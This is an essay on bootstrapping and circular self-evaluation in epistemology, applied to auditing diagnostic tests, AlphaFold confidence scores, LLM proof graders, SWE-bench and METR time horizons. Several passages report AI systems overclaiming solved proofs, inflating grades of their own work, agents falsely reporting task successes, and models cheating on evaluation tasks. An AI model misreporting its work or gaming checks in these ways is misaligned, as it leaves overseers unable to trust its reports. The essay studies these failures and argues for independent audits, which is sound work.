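Reliabilists seem to have to accept step 1, because the gauge is reliable and Roxanne has no evidence against it. To avoid the conclusion, they would have to reject step 2, 3 or 4, and Barnett argues that rejecting any of these has drawbacks.

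Step 2 rests on a principle called closure. If someone is justified in believing certain claims and can see that they entail another claim, she has justification for believing that one too. "The gauge reads full" and "the tank is full" entail that the gauge is right. Without closure, Roxanne could be justified in believing both and still justified in having no opinion on whether the gauge is right.

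Step 3 looks weaker, because small risks of error add up. An author can justifiably believe each claim in her book while doubting that all of them are true. But ten readings are too few for this to weaken the step much. As for step 4, a gauge that showed one of five possible readings at random would have about a one in 10 million chance of being right ten days in a row. Someone who really was justified in believing that all ten readings were correct could hardly remain undecided about the gauge.

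Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the problem arises even without generalising from ten days to the future. If Roxanne already knew that her gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" from a single reading that it was always right.

### Easy knowledge and epistemic circularity

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. Many theories allow someone to gain knowledge from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. Cohen calls this basic knowledge, and he thinks it makes other knowledge too easy to get. Melchior discusses one of Cohen's examples in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*. A table looks red, so someone concludes that it is red, and therefore that it isn't a white table under red light. The logic is fine, but a white table under red light would have looked the same. A doctor would reason the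 same way if she concluded from A's result that a patient is ill, and therefore that A hasn't mistaken a healthy man's scar for disease.

The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they trust it, leads to a regress. They can find out whether it is reliable only by learning that some of its answers are true, which takes another source, and they would first have to know that the other source is reliable too. This is the ancient problem of the criterion, and it could mean that nobody knows anything. Melchior concludes that philosophers must accept easy knowledge, give up closure or become sceptics. A second thermometer can reveal a fault in the first, but it doesn't solve the problem, because someone with no third source still can't tell whether both are wrong.

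William Alston gave the name "epistemic circularity" to arguments that defend a source of belief with premises that depend on the same source. His main example is sense perception. To check whether past perceptions were accurate, people have to look, listen or touch again. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable. Alston thought that basic sources such as perception and memory could be defended only this way, and that the defence could justify belief in their reliability if they were in fact reliable. But he also pointed out that believers in crystal balls could argue the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Thomas Reid had made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he ridiculed the idea of finding out whether a man is honest by asking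 him.

Nobody can check perception as a whole without relying on it, but a fuel gauge and a classifier are not basic sources in this sense. Roxanne can check her gauge with a dipstick, and the hospital can check its classifier with a laboratory culture. The sceptic's problem about perception therefore doesn't justify using either one to score itself.

### What is wrong with Roxanne's test

Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne's test could not have gone against the gauge. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

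- The investigator isn't justified in believing the claim beforehand.
- She knows in advance that she won't end up justified in believing that the claim is false.
- She knows in advance that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum thinks that no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. Every story the jester tells happens to be true, but the king still learns nothing about the jester's love life, because he would have heard the same sort of stories either way.

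Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because some good methods can give only one answer. Anyone who checks whether she is conscious will find that she is. Titelbaum replies that she was already justified in believing it before she checked, so her check doesn't meet the first condition. In a later paper, Cohen makes a similar point about someone who tests his colour vision by using it. If red things always looked green to him, the test would not reveal it.

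Jonathan Weisberg locates the fault in the reasoning. In *Bootstrapping in General* (2010) he proposes a rule called No Feedback. Roughly, it forbids people from drawing conclusions from their data and then using those conclusions to support something that the data alone don't support. Roxanne's data are ten gauge readings, which alone don't make it likely that the gauge works. She gets the missing support by adding ten beliefs about the tank, all taken from the same readings. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp object that Weisberg's rule forbids too much and that more modest restrictions would be enough.

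Barnett rejects step 1. On this view, Roxanne isn't justified in believing any reading, even on the first morning, because she has no prior justification for thinking that the gauge is reliable. Her final conclusion is unjustified simply because its premises are.

This doesn't mean she should ignore the gauge. Barnett argues that her confidence in a reading should normally equal the gauge's expected reliability, which is an average over how reliable it might be. Suppose a source answers yes/no questions, and there is an even chance that it is perfect or just guessing. Its expected reliability is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. Someone who is 75% confident in each answer will expect 75 out of 100 answers to be right on average, just as she did before she asked anything. If she is 90% confident in each answer instead, she is treating the source as if it had an 80% chance of being perfect,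 although she has no evidence for raising that chance from 50%.

This version of the diagnosis also covers people who know that their source is good. Barnett describes Charles, who knows that his barometer is either reliable or perfect. He treats every reading as certain, and after 100 days he concludes that the barometer is perfect. The doctor could do the same with A, even though she knows that it is right about 98% of the time. If she records each of its answers as the truth, her notes on the next 1,000 patients will show no errors by A.

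### Can reliabilists explain the mistake?

Some philosophers accept that Roxanne can become justified in this way. James Van Cleve argues that the alternative is scepticism, which is worse. Philosophers who accept bootstrapping can still object that it won't persuade anyone who doubts the gauge, because that person will also doubt the readings. They can also object that it can't restore lost trust. If a mechanic tells Roxanne that gauges of this model tend to stick, she has a reason to doubt every reading, however many she collects. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither objection covers the original case, in which nobody doubts the gauge and Roxanne just doesn't know whether it works. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, also finds recent attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge unconvincing.

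Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, defends reliabilism differently, by denying that Roxanne's reasoning meets the theory's standard for justification. Her ten-day routine would give any gauge a perfect score, even a broken one. Bootstrapping therefore often leads to false beliefs, so it is an unreliable process, and a reliabilist can say that its conclusions are unjustified.

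Vogel had raised three objections to this defence:

- Roxanne's reasoning belongs to many types, and it is arbitrary to judge it as bootstrapping. Briesen answers that this is just the generality problem, which reliabilists have to solve anyway, and that any good solution will count her belief as unjustified.
- Every step is reliable, so it is hard to see how the whole could be unreliable. Briesen relies on Weisberg here, who blames the last step because it breaks the No Feedback rule.
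- Reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic. Briesen replies that they don't need it to defend the view that people have justified beliefs about the world. They need it only to show that people are justified in believing that they have them, and he is willing to give that up.

The reply about types is the least satisfying, since it depends on a solution that nobody has found. It also makes the verdict on Roxanne depend on the other sources people might bootstrap from. If nearly all fuel gauges work, drivers who follow her routine will nearly always reach true conclusions, so the routine will count as reliable unless it is grouped with bootstrapping from unreliable sources such as crystal balls. Yet her reasoning seems just as bad when nearly all gauges work.

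Titelbaum doubts that reliabilists can escape so easily. He suspects that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either closure or externalism. The doctor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even if Roxanne's conclusion is justified, she can't use her routine to tell a good gauge from a bad one, which is what a hospital needs to do when it chooses between A and B.

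### Counting every disagreement as a win

Roxanne has only one source. Elga defends the equal weight view by showing that someone with two sources can make the same mistake. Two friends watch many horse races and write down which horse they think won each one. They start out thinking they are equally good judges, and they never learn the official results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about 70. She would then be almost certain that she had the better record and so was the better judge.

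Elga calls this absurd, because all she has learned is that they disagreed 100 times. It would be just as absurd if she had judged most of the races correctly, because she couldn't have learned that by comparing notes with her friend. He concludes that she should have been 50% confident each time. The same argument rules out giving her friend's verdicts more weight than her own.

Suppose a hospital runs both A and B on every patient, and a manager counts each disagreement as an error by B because A has the better record. He will record all 116 disagreements worked out earlier as errors by B, and no errors by A. He will wrongly credit A in the 18 cases where B was right, and he will miss the two cases where both were wrong.

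The log becomes dangerous if A gets worse. Suppose an update raises A's errors from 20 to 200 in 1,000, while B still fails on 10% of patients whether A is right or wrong:

| | A's real errors | A's errors in the log | B's real errors | B's errors in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 0 | 100 | 116 |
| After the update | 200 | 0 | 100 | 260 |

A is now twice as bad as B, but the log makes it look as though B has deteriorated. The manager may well get rid of B as a result, though it is the only thing in the hospital that could have revealed the problem.

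He is entitled to prefer A when the two disagree, because outside verdicts established its better record, but he can't treat that preference as a new result. If he gives A an 84.5% chance of being right in each of the 116 original disagreements, he will expect A to have been right in about 98 and B in about 18. These figures only repeat the old record, so they are not further evidence that A is reliable. The number of disagreements, however, is new information. A rise from 116 to 260 shows that at least one method has changed, or that the patients have, provided nobody has decided in advance which method is at fault.

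### When a self-evaluation carries information

Titelbaum's diagnosis suggests separating useful self-evaluations from worthless ones by asking whether a bad system would have given a different result. Even a source's testimony about itself can pass this test to a small degree. Barnett imagines an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. The visitor shouldn't simply believe him, because a knave would also say yes. But a fool would say no half the time, so if the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%.

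Consistency tests work better because a system can clearly fail them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a strong chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to positions that were equivalent under the rules of chess. At least one evaluation in each pair was wrong. A hospital could show A each scan twice, cropping it slightly the second time in a way that doesn't affect the diagnosis. If the two answers differ for 6% of patients, at least 3% of A's answers must be wrong. If they never differ, A may still be making the same mistake both times, as it would with old scars.

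A confidence score is informative once outsiders have checked it against the truth. Biologists can use the confidence score of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because researchers have checked it against shapes measured in experiments. Further training can make a system's confidence less reliable. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI showed that the model's confidence on exam questions closely matched its accuracy after the initial training, but much less closely after the later training that prepared it for release.

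A system can also find some of its own mistakes by reviewing its work, but the review can introduce new ones. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school arithmetic problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. When the researchers used the answer key to make it revise only wrong answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. So the model could fix some mistakes, but it needed someone else to tell it which answers were wrong. GPT-4 is now an old model, and engineers have since trained models to check their reasoning as they go.

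Later work suggests that models struggle to correct an error partly because it is in their own answer. For *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui planted identical errors in models' own answers and in messages from users. The 14 models he tested corrected the errors much less often in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could find these mistakes but often didn't.

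### Language models that grade proofs

Mathematical proofs are useful for comparing a model's judgment of its own work with an outside standard, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof works. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave language models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and human experts marked the proofs. In the first round of testing, every model scored below 5% on average. Yet the models consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

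The researchers also asked two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to mark the whole set of proofs, including their own. They gave both models the experts' marking scheme and a correct solution. The models still awarded points for unjustified steps and inflated some scores by up to 20 times. This is an early result from models now more than a year and a half old, and six problems are a small sample. When the true score is close to zero, even a small error in points also produces a large factor.

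Larger studies soon found better graders. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues collected more than 5,000 proofs by language models and had human experts judge them. The best model they tested as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right verdict on about 85% of proofs, compared with about 90% for people. A much smaller model did about as well as Gemini after the researchers trained it on the experts' verdicts.

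Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader from a Gemini model for *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Its average scores for different models had a correlation above 0.9 with those of human experts. This is good evidence that the grader can rank models, but weaker evidence that its scores are accurate, because a grader that gave every model 20 points too many would still have a perfect correlation. A ranking can also be wrong if the grader favours models that resemble it, as Goel and colleagues found other judges do.

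*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares self-grading with outside grading most directly. The company DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs and another, using scores from human experts, to find faults in them. When the researchers asked the first model to write and assess a proof together, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the fault-finder could easily identify the errors. Its assessments improved after they rewarded it for reporting its errors, but those rewards depended on an outside grader that had learned from people.

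Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid the problem of a lenient grader. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a strict computer language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

Outside standards are harder to find for work that has no agreed right answer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company noted that it had used its own models to make these ratings.

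The ratings could have come out low, as they did in February, so this isn't bootstrapping in Roxanne's sense. But the 26% depends on how often the raters gave Claude credit for work that people had led. If Claude led 8% of the work and the raters wrongly credited it with a fifth of the rest, the result would also be about 26%. The February figure shows that the raters weren't making mistakes at that rate then, but they could have started to as Claude took part in more of the work and it became harder to tell who was leading. The 26% figure has not yet had an outside check, in which people would rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

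## How to audit a record and a self-evaluation against independent checks

An audit compares a sample of a system's outputs with independent verdicts. It can test a track record, such as A's 980 right answers in 1,000, or a self-evaluation, such as an AI agent's report that it has finished a task. A few hundred cases are often enough if the auditors choose and check them properly.

Suppose the hospital decides to audit A. It should take five steps:

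1. State the claim before looking at any results. "A is accurate" is too vague to test. "A is right about at least 97% of the adults scanned here in October, counting unreadable scans as errors" is specific enough to turn out false. Auditors who settle such details afterwards may choose the version that makes A look best, perhaps without noticing.
2. Draw cases at random from all those the claim covers, after A has given its answers. If doctors pick the cases, they will probably pick too many puzzling ones. If staff know in advance which cases will count, they may take extra care with those scans.
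3. Include cases on which A and B agree, because both may be wrong.
4. Hide A's answer from the person who decides what the right answer is. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment often went along with wrong suggestions, and an auditor who does the same will miss A's errors.
5. Measure how often the check itself is wrong.

The fifth step matters most when errors are rare. Suppose A is wrong about 20 of 1,000 patients, and experts check every answer. They catch 90% of A's errors but also wrongly reject 2% of its right answers. They will then report 18 real errors and about 20 false ones, so A will seem to have made about 38 errors instead of 20.

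If the hospital knows both rates, it can correct for them:

true error rate = (reported error rate − share of right answers wrongly rejected) / (share of errors caught − share of right answers wrongly rejected)

Here that gives (3.76% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in its inputs. If the hospital knows only that the experts reject between 1% and 3% of right answers, A's true error rate could be from 0.9% to 3.1%.

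To measure the experts' error rates, the hospital can recheck a random sample of their work with a better method, such as following the patients for several months. It can also mix in cases whose answers it already knows, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A second expert with the same training is a weaker check, since the two may make the same errors.

### Why checking only the disagreements fails

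Disagreements seem like the natural place to look for errors. But take the earlier example in which A and B are both wrong about the same 15 patients. The number of errors the hospital finds then depends on how it scores A:

| How the hospital scores A's 1,000 answers | Errors it counts |
|---|---|
| Against B's answers | 90 |
| Against a perfect third test, used only where A and B disagree | 5 |
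| Against a perfect third test, used on everyone | 20 |

The first count is too high because 85 of the 90 disagreements are B's mistakes. The second is too low because nobody checked the 910 patients on whom A and B agreed, and 15 of A's 20 errors are among them.

Settling only the disagreements makes B look better too, since it lowers B's error count from 100 to 85. The hospital would correctly conclude that A is the better method, but it would think B makes 17 times as many errors as A, when B actually makes five times as many.

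The remedy is to run the third test on some of the agreed cases too. Suppose the hospital tests all 90 disagreements and a random 300 of the 910 agreed cases. On average it will find about 5 wrong answers among the 300, which implies about 15 among all 910. Adding the 5 wrong answers from the disagreements gives about 20 errors in 1,000 cases, or 2%. If the hospital didn't scale up the agreed cases, it would divide 10 errors by 390 patients and get 2.6%.

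The estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 5.5, so chance will typically shift it by about that much. A random sample of 390 patients from all 1,000 would be just as precise, so testing every disagreement saves nothing here. But if A and B shared only 2 errors, testing all 116 disagreements and 300 agreed cases would give a standard error of about 2, compared with about 5 for a random sample of the same size. The hospital can't know which situation it is in until it has tested some of the agreed cases.

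### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers often used to evaluate a new test by running a third test only on the cases where the new one disagreed with an older reference test, a practice called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They did this because the new test may be better than the reference, in which case many of its apparent errors are really the reference's. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that finds 98% of cases but seems to find only 67% because the reference is faulty. The third test was meant to correct for such errors in the reference.

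The statistician Alula Hadgu criticized this practice in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996). It assumes, without checking, that two methods are right whenever they agree. It also can't lower the new test's score, because only disagreements are retested and no agreement can become a disagreement. Even if the hospital settled the 90 disagreements between A and B by coin toss, about 45 would be decided in A's favor, and A's apparent errors would fall from 90 to about 45.

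The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests, advised companies against the practice in 2007. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an older one disagree on 9 people, and a perfect third test sides with the new one on 8 of them. The two tests agree on the other 211 but are both wrong about 7: six people with the condition whom both miss, and one without it whom both flag. The new test's figures come out as follows:

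| | Scored against the older test | After settling only the disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Discrepant analysis makes a test that misses about one ill person in seven seem to miss one in 46. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, but it is no longer clear what the new test agrees with, because the standard is the older test for some people and the third test for others.

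The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by retesting only the cases where two tests disagree, even if the third test is perfect. To get unbiased estimates, researchers must apply a proper reference standard to at least some of the cases where the tests agree. If they have no such standard, they should report how often the two tests agree and not call the result sensitivity or specificity. The FDA also recommends planning the study before collecting the first specimen and including the difficult patients whom researchers sometimes leave out. These recommendations aren't legally binding.

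Discrepant analysis has a partial defence. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures are biased too, and that neither set is always closer to the truth. In the running example, the corrected figure of 5 is closer to the true value of 20 than the uncorrected 90 is. But a company that wants to sell A has a reason to prefer the 5, and readers who see only the corrected figure can't tell how far off it is.

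Hawkins and colleagues also worked out how to calculate estimates and standard errors when researchers retest only a random sample of the cases where two tests agree, a design they credit to Meier. In their invented example, a new test and an imperfect reference test classify 3,000 specimens, and researchers run a perfect third test on 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. Measured against the imperfect reference, the new test has a sensitivity of 90%. The sample of 800 gives the correct figure, 95.6%. Settling all the disagreements and trusting every agreement would have given 98.6%. They estimate that a simple random sample would have needed about 1,450 third tests for the same precision. Unlike most ways of estimating error rates without an answer key, their method doesn't assume that the two tests err independently.

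### Correcting a self-evaluation with a small audit

The same idea works when the easily available but imperfect source is the system itself. Suppose an AI agent attempts 10,000 tasks and reports that it succeeded on 92% of them. People audit 200 of the tasks at random. They find 28 that the agent reported as successes but had failed, and none that it reported as failures but had completed successfully.

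In the sample, the agent's reports overstate its success by 28 in 200, or 14 percentage points. The best correction is to subtract the same amount from the full set:

92% − 14% = 78%

The standard error is about 2.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 73% and 83%.

If the auditors had used only their own 200 verdicts, they would still have got 78% on average, but with a standard error of about 2.9 points. A random sample can happen to contain too many easy tasks, which inflates the success rate. The agent probably also reported more successes than usual in such a sample, so comparing its reports on the 200 tasks with those on all 10,000 corrects some of this error. Without the reports, the auditors would have to check about 285 tasks instead of 200 to reach a standard error of 2.5 points.

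Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method averages a model's predictions over a large set of cases, then adds the average difference between truth and prediction in a small checked sample. Survey statisticians had long used a similar calculation, called a difference estimator. The paper extends the idea to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

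The method requires a random sample and correct verdicts from the auditors, but not an accurate self-evaluation. A poor self-evaluation only makes the estimate less precise. If the agent's claims of success were unrelated to whether it succeeded, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, which is worse than ignoring the claims. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the claims less weight when they are uninformative.

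About 1,400 of the 9,200 claimed successes are false, but the correction applies only to the average and doesn't identify which ones. If most of them are in one type of task, the 78% success rate is too high for that type and too low for the rest. The sample also contains only about 16 reported failures. None of them was really a success, but with so few checked, as many as 17% of the other reported failures could be mistaken. That would raise the overall success rate by only about 1.4 points.

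Auditors could use the same method to correct Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude led. They would first have to agree on what counts as leading and measure how often two people rate the same piece of work differently.

### AlphaFold's confidence and crystal maps

Structural biologists have audited AlphaFold's self-evaluation in unusual detail. AlphaFold, a learned system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score is AlphaFold's prediction of how closely the distances between nearby atoms will match those in an experimental structure. A pLDDT of 90 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right, although biologists describe scores above 90 as "very high confidence".

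AlphaFold's predictions can be compared with structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures, but those structures are themselves interpretations. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, calculate a map of where its electrons are dense, and fit a model of the atoms to the map. Because parts of the map can be unclear, some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be right where it differs from a model in the archive.

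Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by comparing the predictions with the maps directly. Calculating a map usually requires a model, because X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases (how the peaks of the waves line up), and the calculation needs both. Crystallographers often take approximate phases from a model they already have, which can make the map look like that model. A map made with the deposited model's phases would therefore have been biased in that model's favour.

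The researchers therefore made new maps from the original X-ray measurements without information from the deposited models. They took their first phases from AlphaFold's predictions, then improved the model and the map in repeated rounds. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, an earlier paper from the same group, describes the software that automates this. The maps weren't independent of AlphaFold, but any remaining bias would have made them agree more closely with its predictions, so a conflict between a prediction and one of these maps is strong evidence against the prediction.

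They started with 215 structures from a six-month period, all solved by a technique that crystallographers tend to use on harder proteins, and kept the 102 with the best maps. This selection may also have favoured AlphaFold, since a poor prediction is a worse starting point for a map. Predictions have generally worked well as starting points. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by the system's developers, they have succeeded even for some proteins where every model derived from the archive had failed.

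The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, where 1 is a perfect match, and the deposited models averaged 0.86. The deposited models also fitted the maps much better where they differed from the predictions. This is good evidence that AlphaFold's disagreements with the archive are mostly AlphaFold's errors, and it justifies using the deposited models to measure the size of those errors.

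Terwilliger and colleagues did this for the central carbon atom of each residue. They measured the distances in ångströms (Å), and two bonded carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart:

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median distance from the deposited model | Share more than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
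| For comparison: the same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

About one in ten of the very confident predictions was badly wrong by this measure. The last row matters because proteins are flexible, so the same protein can have slightly different shapes in different crystals. This might explain up to half of those cases.

The researchers also checked side chains, the parts that distinguish one type of amino acid from another, against the maps. Among residues with a confidence of at least 70, 20% of the side chains were in a clearly different position from that in the deposited model, and 7% clearly conflicted with the map. Between pairs of crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. The researchers expect AlphaFold's true error rate for side chains to lie between 7% and 20%. Residues that the original papers had singled out as important for the protein's function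 were wrong just as often as the rest.

Errors became steadily more common as AlphaFold's confidence fell, and the overall rates were consistent with DeepMind's own tests, so these results don't show that the confidence score is faulty. But biologists may mistakenly take "very high confidence" to mean that they no longer need an experiment. A 2 Å error may be harmless to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket.

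The archive isn't a random sample of proteins, and better maps can't fix that. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* examined regions that had low confidence scores but a realistic, protein-like shape. AlphaFold had predicted some of them mostly correctly. The survey found 551 predictions of human proteins with a long region of this kind, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered enough of the region to check it. Proteins that fold stably are easier to study by experiment and tend to get high confidence scores from AlphaFold, so biologists know much less about how often its low scores are too low.

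### What later studies found about AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Its developers tested its confidence scores on data they hadn't used for training. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) treats this test as independent evidence that the scores track accuracy.

Outsiders ran a stricter test in CASP, a regular competition in which teams submit predictions before they can see the experimental answers, so nobody can train on the test cases or adjust a claim afterwards. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) compared predicted with actual accuracy for 54 entrants on 93 parts of proteins. Methods that used features from AlphaFold 3, especially its separate confidence score for each atom, were best at estimating their own local accuracy.

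*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) is much more critical. AlphaFold normally generates five candidate structures and ranks them by confidence. On 100 proteins unlike those in its training data, AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate candidate first only about 25% of the time, and AlphaFold 2 did so at most 35% of the time. Choosing at random would pick the best one 20% of the time.

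AlphaFold 3's wrong choices lowered the score for overall shape by only about 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the candidates must usually have been almost equally good. The worst choices lowered that score by up to 0.17, and a similar score for how well the chains fit together by more than 0.40. A biologist is more likely to want to know which proteins AlphaFold has predicted well. AlphaFold 3's confidence is a useful but far from perfect guide to this, since its correlation with accuracy was 0.59 for single proteins and 0.72 for complexes of several chains.

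Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 was more confident about proteins that resembled a structure available before its training cutoff. They suggest that confidence partly reflects familiarity instead of quality, although even a perfect confidence score would show this pattern if AlphaFold 3 is also more accurate on familiar proteins. Their mutation test is stronger evidence. After they replaced 20% of a protein's residues with ones chosen to disrupt it, AlphaFold 3 still had an average confidence of 0.62, just above the usual threshold for a confident prediction. Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so their true shapes are unknown, but it is unlikely that most would still fold normally.

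A confidence score that works for the shape of a normal protein may not work for the effect of a mutation. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared the changes AlphaFold 3 predicted at the site of a mutation with the changes found by experiment. The match was about equally good at every level of confidence, so keeping only the high-confidence structures didn't improve it.

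It also matters whether the test cases are newer than the system's training data. *The MODNAP benchmark set for modeling ribose-based modified nucleic acid* tested AlphaFold 3 on chemically modified DNA and RNA. For modified DNA, 92.7% of its predictions were within 2 Å of structures released before its training cutoff, but only 25% were within 2 Å of later ones. The 25% figure may come from very few structures. For RNA-protein complexes, the drop was much smaller, from 96.3% to 93.8%. An audit that mixed old and new structures would have overstated how well AlphaFold 3 does on new modified DNA.

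Biologists can turn AlphaFold's confidence scores into probabilities when they have some experimental structures of the kind they are studying. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) examines scores for how well AlphaFold has predicted the contact between two proteins. People often read these scores as chances of success, but the scores can be far off, especially when the standard for success is strict. The researchers fitted a curve to predictions with known answers, which gives the share of successes at each score. The curve can only rise or stay level, so it never reverses AlphaFold's ranking.

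A curve fitted to one collection of complexes transferred poorly to 304 complexes from another source, where it was less accurate than the raw scores at two of the three standards the researchers tested. But fitting a new curve to about 30 of the 304 was enough to bring predicted and actual success rates closer together at those two standards. At the strictest standard, where the raw scores were furthest off, even the smallest samples they tried helped substantially. Sagadinov and colleagues warn that predictions for the same complex tend to succeed or fail together, so a biologist should count complexes, not predictions, when deciding whether the sample is large enough.

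### When the check is wrong

Automatic checks can score thousands of outputs, but they can also repeat the same mistake across all of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it solves the problem. The set is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems in 2024.

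In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

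The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so such tests should be unusually common among these problems. The audit found them in at least 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. Learning about the other 362 would require auditing a random sample of them. If a sample of 60 had no such flaws, the share in the whole benchmark would probably be below about 20%.

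Auditing the problems that models often fail also tends to miss tests that are too lenient. These tests accept wrong solutions, so models are unlikely to fail those problems often. The selection resembles discrepant analysis, because the auditors checked cases where the model's answer and the test conflicted but left most agreements unchecked. It was still a reasonable way to find broken tests quickly, and it was enough to establish that the benchmark had a serious problem.

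A check can also give very different results because nobody has settled what counts as success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half the time. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

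METR described its June figures as not robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody should take the 270-hour figure literally. The 11.3-hour figure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Auditors can avoid part of this problem by deciding how to score cheating before they see any results. When the right rule is unclear, they can report both figures, as the FDA suggests for medical tests that sometimes give inconclusive results. An employer who wants to give the model real work should use the lower figure, because a task the model cheated on still hasn't been done.
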